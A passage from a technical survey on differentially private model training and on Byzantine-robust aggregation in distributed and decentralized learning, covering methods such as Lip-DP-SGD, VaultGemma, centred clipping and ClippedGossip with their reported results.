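v ← g(new parameters) + (1 − a)(v − g(old parameters))

where a is between 0 and 1 and the two gradients g come from the same sample. Ordinary momentum averages gradients from earlier parameters, which are out of date. Subtracting the gradient at the old parameters corrects for this, and because both gradients share most of their sampling noise, much of the noise cancels.

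PriSMA provides local privacy without assuming a common bound on the sampled gradients. If each of n workers holds N examples, its learning error is on the order of (√d/(√n·N·ε))^(2/5), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier exponent was 1/3. With a million parameters, 100 workers, 10,000 examples per worker and ε = 1, the expression in brackets is 0.01, so the new exponent lowers the error from about 0.22 to 0.16. Ten times as much data per worker would reduce the error by a factor of 2.5 instead of 2.2.

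### Limiting the weights instead of the gradients

Barczewski and Ramon (2023), in *DP-SGD with weight clipping*, avoid gradient clipping by restricting the network so that its gradients have a known maximum norm. After each step, their algorithm, Lip-DP-SGD, scales down each layer's weights if their norm exceeds a set value. The norm of an example's gradient for one layer is then at most the product of the norm of the layer's input, the maximum slope of the loss, and the largest factor by which the later layers together can amplify a signal. The algorithm scales the noise to this bound.

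The limit on stretching depends on the current weights, which already contain noise from earlier steps, so using them reveals nothing new. If the weights are small, the algorithm can add less noise. However, Barczewski and Ramon also divide each layer's gradients by the longest input to that layer in the batch. If an added record has an input twice as long as any other, it halves all the other scaled gradients, and the limit for one example does not cover that change. A safe implementation would need a maximum input length that doesn't depend on the data.

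Barczewski and Ramon prove that if the algorithm converges without noise, it reaches a local optimum among the networks that satisfy the weight limit. The best unrestricted network may lie outside that set. If it does, the final weights sit at the limit, which is easy to check. By contrast, someone who sees only the clipped average cannot tell how much bias clipping caused.

The limit can also be much higher than the actual gradients. A residual block, which adds its input to its output, can double a signal even if its own layers do not amplify it. Ten such blocks can multiply it by up to 1,024, and the noise must be scaled to that worst case.

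Lip-DP-SGD outperformed ordinary DP-SGD on all seven tabular datasets Barczewski and Ramon tested. It raised accuracy from 82.4% to 83.1% on one, and from 76.3% to 81.9% on another, about students dropping out. It also did better on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. All of these tasks are small, and the method so far covers only feed-forward networks, whose connections contain no loops, trained with loss functions whose slope is bounded.

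## What private training loses in practice: accuracy, fairness and computing cost

Training with per-example clipping and noise usually gives a less accurate model than ordinary training on the same data, and it takes more computation. The drop in accuracy is small when the model has already learned most of what it needs from public data, and large when it has to learn from the private data alone.

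### Image classifiers

Researchers have mostly tested private image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. In 2016, Abadi and colleagues reached 67% accuracy with ε = 2 and 73% with ε = 8, at δ = 10⁻⁵ and with one image as the unit of privacy. The same network reached about 80% without private training. They took its lower layers from a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset that they treated as public.

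Accuracy can be much lower without public data. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) lists 56.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 for the method of *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022) without such data. With larger models, more computation and more pre-training data, the 2022 paper reached 83.8% on ImageNet, a much harder dataset, at ε = 0.5 and δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷. Rao and colleagues report 83% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 without pre-training, but this score is not comparable with the 56.4% because their guarantee covers only the images and treats the labels as public.

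Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, question whether such results carry over to sensitive data, because public pre-training images often resemble the "private" images in CIFAR-10 but not medical scans. They propose testing on chest X-rays and retinal photographs, and comparing each result with a pre-trained model that has never seen the private data. That model has ε = 0, so a private model that does no better has gained nothing from training on the private data.

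Whether privacy is guaranteed per image or per patient also matters more for medical images. The X-ray dataset has 224,316 images from 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 per patient. If the guarantee is ε = 3 per image, it weakens to about 10 for a patient with the average number of images.

### The largest private language models

The main example of a language model trained privately from the start is still VaultGemma (ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sequence). Google released it in 2025 as the largest open model of its kind. Sinha (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a talk given in June, still used it to show that differential privacy works at production scale. *VaultGemma* compares its scores, in per cent, with those of two models trained without privacy:

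| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (questions about social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

On these tests, VaultGemma scores about the same as GPT-2, which was released six years earlier, in 2019. Private training may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's training data and older design. VaultGemma did pass the memorisation test described earlier, which every non-private Gemma model failed.

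Its developers chose its size and batch size using scaling laws, formulas fitted to many small training runs to predict the result of a large one. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in masked words, at 18 levels of noise. They predicted the loss from the model's size, the number of steps and the ratio of noise to batch size. Their privacy guarantee is per person, assuming each person contributes one sequence of 512 tokens, with δ = 10⁻⁸.

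Researchers found that the best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. With 10²² arithmetic operations for training, the best model has about 100 million parameters with privacy and about 10 billion without it. Each parameter receives its own noise, so a larger model receives more noise in total, while the limit on each example's gradient stays the same.

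A private model also has to process more text for its size. Without privacy, the usual recommendation is about 20 training tokens per parameter. For ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues found that 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter typically works well. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens in 100,000 batches. That is about 53,000 tokens per parameter, or about four passes through its training data.

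More computation eventually stops helping. For a batch of B examples from a dataset of N, the noise on the average gradient is zC/B, and z grows in proportion to the sampling probability B/N. The noise is therefore proportional to

C√(T ln(1/δ))/(εN)

and the batch size cancels out. This holds once z is well above 1. From then on, only more data, a larger ε or fewer steps reduce the noise. With 100 million people and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues found almost no improvement beyond about 10²⁰ operations, where the best model has 114 million parameters. They estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally would take data from a billion people, ε ≈ 10 and about 10²³ operations. VaultGemma got by with ε ≤ 2 partly because it protects sequences instead of people, and it had more than 12 billion of them.

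*VaultGemma* reports that a revised version of these laws predicted the model's final loss to within 1%. But the laws predict only the loss, and a model with a low loss can still get many facts wrong.

### Facts that private models fail to learn

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked models to write Wikipedia articles from their titles and had another language model check each claim against the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 50.3% for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which had the same training data as VaultGemma. GPT-2, released before any of these articles existed, scored 39.1%. On articles about AI, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-2, 51.9% for Gemma 3 and 49.4% for Gemma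 2.

They also fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on 20,355 articles, with each 512-token sequence as the unit of privacy. On AI topics that GPT-J could not have known, it got 32.9% of claims right before fine-tuning and 37.7% after fine-tuning without privacy. After private fine-tuning, it got 33.8% right with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. Human raters also found fewer true claims in the private model's articles at ε = 16. The private models' next-word probabilities were flatter, which may make a wrong name or date more likely.

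Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. Differential privacy does not by definition require this failure, because a guarantee of ε = 13 per example weakens to ε = 780 for 60 copies, which allows the model to learn the fact perfectly. The model failed because there was too much noise relative to the data, so a larger dataset with the same ε could give a different result.

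The noise that keeps a model from learning repeated facts can also keep it from memorizing repeated secrets. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, put email addresses and phone numbers into fine-tuning data between 1 and 50 times each, then prompted the model with the text that preceded them. Without privacy, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 completed 94.7% of those that appeared 20 times. With ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ per example, four models completed none in 9,600 attempts. The guarantee for a secret that occurs 50 times is only ε = 250, which is too weak to ensure this protection, so a better attack might still extract such secrets.

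After fine-tuning without privacy, VaultGemma, one of the four models, completed 45.8% of the secrets that occurred 50 times. Private pre-training protects only the pre-training data.

### Is it the clipping or the noise?

Noor and colleagues trained each model in three ways: normally, with clipping at C = 1 but no noise, and with both clipping and noise. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The accuracy below, in per cent, is for MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Random guessing gives about 33%.

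| Model | Normal training | Clipping only | Clipping and noise, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 78.8 | 80.7 | 47.4 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 86.5 | 86.3 | 73.8 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 74.6 | 78.3 | 58.0 |
| VaultGemma, 1 billion | 54.1 | 63.9 | 32.4 |

Clipping alone did not lower scores here and often raised them. Adding the noise lowered scores by 12 to 33 points and left VaultGemma at the level of guessing.

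Private training loses much less accuracy in other settings. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, fine-tuned all the weights of the same Llama model on texts of 4,096 tokens. The model reached 95.2% on sorting news articles by topic without privacy, 94.1% with ε = 2 and 67.1% with ε = 0.7, all at δ = 10⁻⁵. On answering questions, the private model at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶ matched the non-private one at about 61%. Both the tasks and the tuning differed from those of Noor and colleagues, who kept the same learning rate and a batch of only 64 for all three kinds of training. Keeping these fixed isolates the effect of the noise, but private training usually needs much larger batches.

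An experiment on images seems to show the opposite. In *Inference and Interference*, Watson, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained the network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the settings for ε = 1 (C = 1, z = 2.4), switching off clipping and noise one at a time. Noise without clipping reached the same final accuracy as ordinary training, while clipping without noise lost a significant amount of accuracy.

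The two results are compatible. When noise pushes the parameters off course, the gradients grow and pull them back. Clipping limits this correction, so the model recovers less well, and the noise-only test therefore understates the harm of noise in private training. Watson and colleagues also used plain SGD, in which clipping shortens the steps, whereas Noor and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales each step and so largely undoes the shortening.

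Watson and colleagues also tested when the harm occurs by switching between ordinary and private training partway through a run. In these tests, where a fully private run had ε ≈ 7, the method used second determined the final loss. The model got worse after a switch to private training and recovered after a switch to ordinary training. They explain that the loss stays low in only a few directions around a good solution, so random noise in millions of dimensions almost always raises it.

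Clipping alone has a modest effect in other measurements. *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2022) reports that it lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 74.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.0% to 98.9% on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues refuted this method's privacy guarantee, but the error concerned only the noise, so it does not affect these figures. In tests without noise on a model for the SwiftKey phone keyboard, *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) found that thresholds below 0.001 harmed training and thresholds above 0.1 hardly improved it.

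### Who loses the most accuracy

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. In 2019, Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for groups with few training examples. Their private model for classifying gender from photographs was much less accurate on Black faces than on white ones, and the gap was wider than in the non-private model.

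Clipping can cause this by changing the direction of the average gradient. Suppose a batch has 90 examples from a large group, each with gradient (1, 0), and 10 from a small group, each with gradient (0, 9). The small group's gradients are longer because the model fits that group badly. The plain average is (0.9, 0.9), so the step helps both groups equally, because the small group's longer gradients make up for its fewer examples. Clipping at C = 1 changes the average to (0.9, 0.1), which leaves the small group with a ninth of the large group's influence.

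The noise makes things worse because, with z = 1, its standard deviation on each entry of the average is 0.01, which is about 1% of the large group's signal and 10% of the small group's.

Maria Esipova and colleagues argued in 2022 that this change of direction is the most important source of the unequal loss. One remedy is to scale all gradients in the batch by the same factor, which preserves the direction. In the example, dividing everything by 9 gives (0.1, 0.1). Both groups count equally again, but the larger group's signal is nine times weaker relative to the same noise, so the model loses some accuracy on that group.

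The accuracy loss need not be unequal. The guarantee of differential privacy weakens as a group grows, so it does little by itself to limit what a model can learn about thousands of people. Leonard Berrada and colleagues reported in 2023 that private medical image classifiers they had fine-tuned from pre-trained models had no larger gaps between demographic groups than non-private ones. This fits the explanation above, because a pre-trained model may already fit the small group fairly well, in which case that group's gradients are not much longer than the others.

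### What per-example clipping costs to compute

Per-example clipping needs the length of each example's gradient before the gradients are summed. Ordinary training needs only the sum over the batch, which it gets for each layer by multiplying two matrices, one with the layer's inputs and one with the derivatives of the loss with respect to its outputs. Storing each gradient separately takes as much memory per example as the model itself. For a billion parameters at 4 bytes each, that is 4 gigabytes per example, or 4 terabytes for a batch of 1,000.

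But clipping requires only the gradient's length, and the computer can often find it without forming the gradient. In the hospital model, the length is the size of the error times the length of (a₁, a₂, 1). For hospital 2 this is 2 × √11 ≈ 6.63, the same as before. The computer then multiplies each example's loss by min(1, C/length) and runs the backward pass again. Scaling a loss scales its gradient by the same factor, so the second pass gives the sum of the clipped gradients directly.

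Text complicates this, because every token in a sequence contributes to the same gradient. If token t has input vector aₜ and output slope gₜ at some layer, the squared length of the gradient for that layer is

Σₛ Σₜ (aₛ · aₜ)(gₛ · gₜ)

where both sums run over all the tokens. This method is called ghost clipping. It stores two tables of T × T numbers for each example, where T is the number of tokens. The alternative, fast gradient clipping, forms each example's gradient for one layer at a time and discards it after measuring its length.

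Whether fast gradient clipping or ghost clipping takes less memory depends on the length of the text. The largest layers of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 have 8,192 × 2,048 weights, so fast gradient clipping needs to store about 16.8 million numbers per example. Ghost clipping needs 2.1 million for a text of 1,024 tokens, 33.6 million for 4,096 tokens and 20 billion for 100,000 tokens.

Ullah and colleagues avoid both problems by estimating each gradient's length. They multiply the tables by a random matrix with only 32 columns, and the squared length of the result equals the true squared length on average. An estimate that is too low can leave a clipped gradient longer than C, so their privacy analysis requires slightly more noise. At ε = 0.7 and δ = 10⁻⁵, z rises from 4.07 to 4.35.

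Compared with ordinary private training, this cut the computation by 98% and the peak memory by 39% on the largest layer for a text of 4,096 tokens. The memory saving is smaller because the computer still has to store the layer's inputs and gradients. Accuracy stayed close to that of exact clipping at ε = 2 and ε = 9.

These savings are relative to other private methods. Abadi and colleagues reported in 2016 that one pass through CIFAR-10 took about 180 seconds with private training, compared with 40 for non-private training. VaultGemma's developers computed the clipped gradients in parallel on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, processing four sequences at a time on each chip and running 64 rounds for every update. Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* adds that private training is less stable, with more risk that the loss suddenly rises or training fails.

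## Centred clipping: using earlier rounds to limit adversarial workers

One adversarial worker can set a plain average to any value, as hospital 4 did. Clipping every vector to length C prevents this, but C has to be about as large as the lengths of the honest vectors, which can be long even when they barely differ from one another. Centred clipping instead limits each vector's distance from the previous round's result, so adversarial workers can shift the average less.

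### When medians fail without an adversary

Earlier defences replaced the average with a rule for finding the middle of the vectors. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each entry separately. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. Krum picks the one vector with the smallest total squared distance to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values of each entry and averages the rest.

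A single worker cannot dictate the result of any of these rules, but Karimireddy and colleagues show that the medians and Krum can be inaccurate even when every worker is honest. Suppose an odd number of workers each send 1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, and the plain average of 101 workers is typically within about 0.1 of 0. The median and Krum always return either 1 or −1, however many workers there are.

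In this example the errors cancel over many rounds, so training mainly loses the benefit of having many workers. But with lopsided noise they don't cancel. Karimireddy and colleagues give a distribution on the numbers above 1, with density 3/x⁴. Its mean is 1.5 but its median is about 1.26, and adding workers only brings the result closer to 1.26.

Karimireddy and colleagues also tested this on MNIST with 16 honest workers. Each class was half as common as the one before it, so the first two classes made up about 75% of the images. Each worker computed its gradient on one image at a time. Most of the gradients came from the two common classes, so the middle of the vectors lay among them. With either median or Krum, the model reached only 75% accuracy, which is what a model scores if it recognises just those two classes. The trimmed mean and centred clipping did not have this limit. They think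 medians may be good enough for ordinary image recognition with large batches, where the noise is nearly bell-shaped, but advise caution with imbalanced data or text.

### Why it matters who sent what

A rule can limit the harm in every single round and still fail over a whole run. Karimireddy and colleagues prove this for every method whose result stays the same if someone shuffles each round's vectors among the workers. All the rules above belong to this group, because they look only at the current round. If there are enough workers, then for any such method there is a loss on which the final error is at least of the order of

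(f/n)σ²/μ

however long training runs. Here μ is the smallest curvature of the loss, so the error is largest on flat losses.

The proof compares two situations that look the same to the server. Suppose 1,000 workers train a single number x. In the first situation, all workers are honest, and each one's gradient is x − 30 one time in a hundred and x otherwise. The average gradient is x − 0.3, so the optimum is 0.3, and σ is about 3. In the second situation, 940 honest workers always send x, so the optimum is 0. The other 60 are adversarial and together send x − 30 as often as all 1,000 workers would in the first situation. This takes about ten of them per round, and the chance of needing more than 60 is below one in ten billion. The server receives the same collection of vectors either way, so its answer must be wrong by at least 0.15 in one of the two situations.

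A server that kept a record of what each worker sent could distinguish the two situations. In the first, every worker's long-run average is x − 0.3. In the second, 940 workers average x and the adversarial workers average x − 5.

This works only if the same workers stay adversarial. If a different set of workers could be adversarial in each round, the proof would cover every method, including those with memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, so that an adversary cannot return under a new name.

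Known attacks exploit the same weakness with small deviations that are hard to distinguish from the noise in honest gradients and add up over many rounds. In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) found that the deviations in the "A Little Is Enough" attack pointed in almost the same direction in successive rounds, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.94, where 1 means identical directions. When they reversed the deviation in every other round, training converged normally.

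### One round of centred clipping

Centred clipping uses a reference vector v, normally the previous round's aggregate, and a radius τ, which plays the role of C:

1. Subtract v from each worker's vector.
2. Clip each difference to length τ.
3. Average the clipped differences and add the result to v.

The server uses the new v to update the model and as the reference for the next round. It can also repeat the three steps within a round, starting each pass from the latest v.

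Suppose v = (2, 1), τ = 1, and worker 5 is adversarial:

| Worker | Vector sent | Difference from v | Length | Clipped difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.6, 1.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (2.3, 0.6) | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| 3 | (1.7, 1.4) | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (−0.3, 0.4) |
| 4 | (3.2, 2.6) | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 5 | (−28, −39) | (−30, −40) | 50 | (−0.6, −0.8) |

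The clipped differences average (0.12, 0.16), so the new aggregate is (2.12, 1.16). This is about 0.55 from the honest workers' mean of (2.45, 1.6), and a second pass would reduce the distance to 0.47. The plain average of all five vectors is (−3.64, −6.52). Ordinary clipping would need C = 4.1 to leave every honest vector unchanged, and worker 5 could then send a vector of length 4.1 in any direction.

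The radius τ determines where the result falls between the average and the geometric median. If τ is very large, one pass returns the plain average. If τ is very small, each difference keeps only its direction, and repeated passes lead to the geometric median, along with its bias.

The work per round in centred clipping grows in proportion to n, whereas Krum compares every pair of vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues add that a single pass is compatible with secure aggregation. But secure aggregation hides individual vectors from the server, so the workers would have to clip their own, and an adversarial worker could skip that step unless the protocol checks it.

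### What the theorem guarantees

In the simplest case, every honest vector lies within a distance ρ of the reference, and τ = ρ. Clipping then leaves the honest vectors unchanged. The f adversarial vectors can shift the average by at most (f/n)ρ. Dividing the honest differences by n instead of n − f adds an error of at most (f/n)ρ. The result is therefore within 2(f/n)ρ of the honest mean, or 0.2ρ if one worker in ten is adversarial.

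Real gradients have no such hard limit. If we can bound only their average squared distance, by about ρ², clipping the honest vectors adds a bias of order ρ²/τ, just as ordinary clipping adds σ²/C. Adversarial workers can shift the result by (f/n)τ. The two errors are equal at τ = ρ/√(f/n), where the squared error is of order (f/n)ρ². Karimireddy and colleagues show that no rule can improve on this order, and that no rule works if more than half of the workers are adversarial.

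Their theorem for centred clipping covers f/n up to 0.1. If D is the distance from the starting reference to the honest mean, then after l passes the expected squared error is at most

3(9.7f/n)^l · D² + 4000(f/n)ρ²

where ρ² is now the average squared distance between two honest vectors. The first term shows how quickly repeated passes correct a bad starting point. At f/n = 0.01, each pass cuts it about tenfold, but at f/n = 0.1 each pass removes only 3%. One pass is enough if the reference is already within about ρ of the honest mean.

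The constant 4000 makes the second term very loose. At f/n = 0.1, the term allows an error 20 times the typical distance between two honest vectors, and it falls below ρ² only if fewer than one worker in 4,000 is adversarial. So the theorem shows how the error scales but gives no useful limit on it for a real system. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants. They also prove the theorem for a slightly different procedure, which uses two thirds of the vectors to find a starting point and the rest for the final pass. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026) still makes the guarantee conditional on the reference being close to the honest mean and the radius suiting that distance.

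### Why workers should send momentum

The error shrinks with ρ, so making the honest vectors more alike reduces it. Worker momentum, the running average of a worker's own gradients that Clip21-SGD2M also uses, does this. A momentum of 0.9, which gives each new gradient a weight of 0.1, reduces the noise in each honest vector to about 23% of σ. A deviation that an adversarial worker repeats in every round does not shrink, so it becomes easier to distinguish from the noise.

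Centred clipping needs worker momentum even though it already uses earlier rounds. Its reference comes from combined results, so shuffling the vectors among the workers changes nothing, and the theorem about shuffled vectors still applies. Server momentum has the same limitation. The theorem doesn't apply to worker momentum because each worker has its own running average. In Karimireddy and colleagues' experiments without momentum, the "A Little Is Enough" attack significantly reduced the accuracy of every robust rule, including centred clipping.

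Combined with any rule whose squared error is of the order of (f/n)ρ², worker momentum brings the average squared gradient length after T steps down to the order of

σ√((1/n + f/n)/T)

leaving out factors that depend on the loss. The error now falls to zero as T grows, provided the momentum moves closer to 1 for longer runs. Without adversarial workers, the rate is σ/√(nT), the best possible. With them, the f/n part does not improve as more workers join. If 3 of 30 workers are adversarial, the expression in the inner brackets is 4/30 instead of 1/30, so training needs about four times as many steps, ignoring constants. A version with recursive momentum, the self-correcting kind in PriSMA, improves the dependence on T from T^(−1/2) to T^(−2/3). Both results assume that all honest workers draw from the same data. With heterogeneous data, an error remains that momentum cannot remove.

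Karimireddy and colleagues tested the combination by training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, using batches of 32 images per worker. Five workers were adversarial, except in a test of inner-product manipulation, an attack that tries to turn the aggregate against the honest direction, where 11 were adversarial. These shares, 20% and 44%, are well above the theorem's limit of 10%. Momentum generally helped every rule, and centred clipping did best in almost all the tests. Against "A Little Is Enough" and inner-product manipulation, it came very close to the accuracy of training without adversaries. Without momentum, its accuracy stayed stable for radii from 0.1 to 1,000 and for one to five passes.

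### A reference point that adversaries know

Özfatura and colleagues argue that these results give a false sense of security. The older attacks place their vectors near the current honest mean, while the server clips around the previous aggregate. Clipping therefore shortens the whole difference between an attack vector and the previous aggregate, including the harmful part. But any worker that knows the step size can work out the previous aggregate from two successive models.

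Clipping also ignores direction, so a vector within τ of the reference passes unchanged whichever way it deviates. Even if all honest workers send the same vector, adversarial workers can hold the aggregate up to τ·f/(n − f) away from it, which is 0.25τ for five adversarial workers out of 25. A median or trimmed mean would return the honest vector exactly. The shift under clipping does little harm early in training, but honest vectors get shorter as the model approaches a good solution, and the shift can eventually be larger than they are.

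Özfatura and colleagues designed an attack that exploits both weaknesses and tested it in nearly the same setting, with ResNet-20, 25 workers and five adversaries. The table compares it with "A Little Is Enough". The figures are test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for a momentum of 0, 0.9 and 0.99:

| Rule | Older attack: 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 | New attack: 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
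| Centred clipping, τ = 1 | 36.9 | 80.1 | 84.6 | 22.8 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| Centred clipping, τ = 0.1 | 40.7 | 72.2 | 80.1 | 20.3 | 39.8 | 64.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 49.6 | 71.8 | 82.9 | 60.7 | 61.9 | 65.9 |
| Geometric median | 31.9 | 32.3 | 72.3 | 37.8 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

Momentum restores nearly all the accuracy of centred clipping with τ = 1 against the older attack. Against the new attack, centred clipping does worse than the trimmed mean at every setting, and far worse without momentum. The abstract reports an accuracy loss of up to 33%, but the main text reports losses of nearly 35% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100 for centred clipping with a momentum of 0.99.

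The result depends on how many workers are adversarial. With only two out of 25, within the theorem's limit, centred clipping with τ = 1 and momentum 0.9 kept 80.0% accuracy under the new attack, compared with 63.9% for the trimmed mean. Without momentum, a single adversarial worker reduced centred clipping's accuracy to 60.4%, while the trimmed mean kept 83.2%.

Part of the loss may also come from the radius. Karimireddy and colleagues scale τ with the weight on new gradients, so it shrinks tenfold at a momentum of 0.9 and a hundredfold at 0.99. Özfatura and colleagues list the same two radii for every momentum. The smaller radius helped against the new attack at 0.99 but not at 0.9. A small radius can also harm training. When the workers' data differed, centred clipping with τ = 0.1 and strong momentum failed to learn properly even without adversaries. The claim that any radius works came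 from tests without momentum in which all workers had similar data.

A filter that rejected vectors pointing away from the reference would not easily catch the attack, and would reject honest workers first. At both radii and all three momentum settings, the malicious vectors were on average more closely aligned with the reference than the honest mean was. At τ = 1 and a momentum of 0.9, the cosine similarity was 0.44 for the malicious vectors and 0.07 for the honest mean.

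Özfatura and colleagues' fix, sequential centred clipping, makes the reference harder to predict. The server clusters workers whose vectors make similar angles with the previous aggregate, then builds small groups by drawing one random worker from each cluster. It averages the first group's vectors and clips that average around the previous aggregate. The result becomes the reference for the second group, and so on. Adversarial workers that send similar vectors tend to fall into the same cluster, so they are spread over different groups.

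On CIFAR-10 with a momentum of 0.9, this repair nearly restored the accuracy of training without adversaries. It works less well when honest vectors vary a lot, because adversarial workers then land in several clusters and can end up in the same group. The first group also still uses a reference that everyone knows. The evidence for the repair is experimental, and an attack designed against it might do more damage than those tested.

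### When adversaries outnumber honest workers in a round

If the server samples only a few workers per round, most of them may be adversarial by chance, and medians and trimmed means then fail. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) analyses a method that clips the changes in workers' gradients between rounds. This limits how far even an adversarial majority can move the estimate, and later rounds with an honest majority can correct it.

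In a simple test, adversarial workers used the rounds in which they had a majority to pull the model back towards its starting point. The method converged to the exact solution with clipping but failed to converge without it. The clipped version also matched or beat the unclipped one under the other attacks. The thesis notes that untested attacks could hurt clipping more.

### Training without a server

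Workers can also train without a server. Each keeps its own copy of the model, takes a training step, and then replaces its copy with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' copies. A single adversarial neighbour can corrupt this average, and the corruption spreads from worker to worker.

He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, apply centred clipping here, with each worker's own model as the reference. Worker i updates its model by

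xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · clip(xⱼ − xᵢ)

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to neighbour j and the clipping radius is τᵢ. The overall share of adversarial workers no longer matters. A worker that can send a different message along every link has influence in proportion to the weight of its links to honest workers. He and colleagues therefore measure the threat by δ_max, the largest total weight that any honest worker gives to adversarial neighbours. They measure the connections among honest workers by γ, which is 0 if the honest network falls into separate parts and 1 if every honest worker has a link to every other.

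With a suitable radius, one exchange multiplies the honest workers' typical distance from their average by at most 1 − γ + c√δ_max, where c is a constant. The models are guaranteed to move closer together only if γ is larger than c√δ_max. Training then reaches a point where the average squared gradient length is of the order of δ_max·ζ²/γ², where ζ again measures data heterogeneity. Adversarial workers can therefore do more harm when the network is poorly connected.

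He and colleagues show with an example that this weakness is not specific to clipping. Two large groups of workers, A and B, are joined by a single link, and one adversarial worker has a link to each group. Every worker in A holds the value 0. In the first case, B also holds 0 and the adversarial worker pretends to connect A to another group that holds 1, so the true average is 0. In the second case, B holds 1 and the adversarial worker pretends to connect A to a group that holds 0, so the true average is 0.5. Group A cannot tell the two cases apart, so its answer must be off by at least 0.25 in one of them, even though the adversarial worker controls only two links.

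Medians do badly on such a network even without an adversary. He and colleagues gave group A the MNIST digits 0 to 4 and group B the digits 5 to 9. A worker at either end of the link receives one model from the other group and many from its own, so a median or trimmed mean discards the other group's model. With the geometric median and the trimmed mean, the models in group A reached only 50% accuracy. Clipping shortens the difference between the other group's model and the worker's own but keeps its direction, so information still crosses the link. Clipped exchange matched plain averaging. Adding a single random link between the groups raised γ from 0.015 to 0.029 and sped up training. In tests with two adversarial workers on better-connected networks of about ten honest ones, clipped exchange did best under all four attacks, and the geometric median came second.

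### How many adversarial neighbours a network can tolerate

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) point out a practical gap in the guarantee in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*. The radius in the theory depends only on the distances to honest neighbours, so a worker would need to know which neighbours are honest. The theory does not cover the rule of thumb, based on the closest neighbours, that He and colleagues used in their experiments.

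The same three researchers derived the breakdown point in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024). Suppose all links have weight 1 and each honest worker has at most b adversarial neighbours. Let μ₂ be the algebraic connectivity of the honest network, which is small when only a few links hold its parts together. If 2b ≥ μ₂, no method can guarantee an improvement on every network with those values of μ₂ and b. If every worker is linked to every other, μ₂ equals the number of honest workers, so a guarantee is possible only if fewer than a third of all workers are adversarial. For two groups of m honest workers with one link between them, μ₂ is at most 2/m, which rules out a guarantee against even one adversarial neighbour. Some networks may tolerate more, because the limit describes the worst network with a given connectivity.

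A fixed clipping radius cannot meet Gaucher and colleagues' definition of robustness. Even after the honest models agree and their differences are zero, an adversarial neighbour can still push a worker's model by the full radius. Their practical rule sets the radius in every exchange to the 2b-th largest distance between a worker and its neighbours, where b is the maximum number of adversarial neighbours. At least b of the 2b farthest neighbours are therefore honest, so adversarial workers cannot raise the radius above the b-th largest honest distance. With b = 1 and distances of 100, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the radius is 0.9. The ARC method uses the same threshold in training with a server.

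| Rule for an honest worker | Guarantee needs | Limit on the adversarial share if everyone is linked |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | μ₂ > 2b | 1/3 |
| Clip at the 2b-th largest distance | μ₂ > 4b | 1/5 |
| Clip at He and colleagues' radius, which requires knowing who is honest | μ₂ > 8b | 1/9 |
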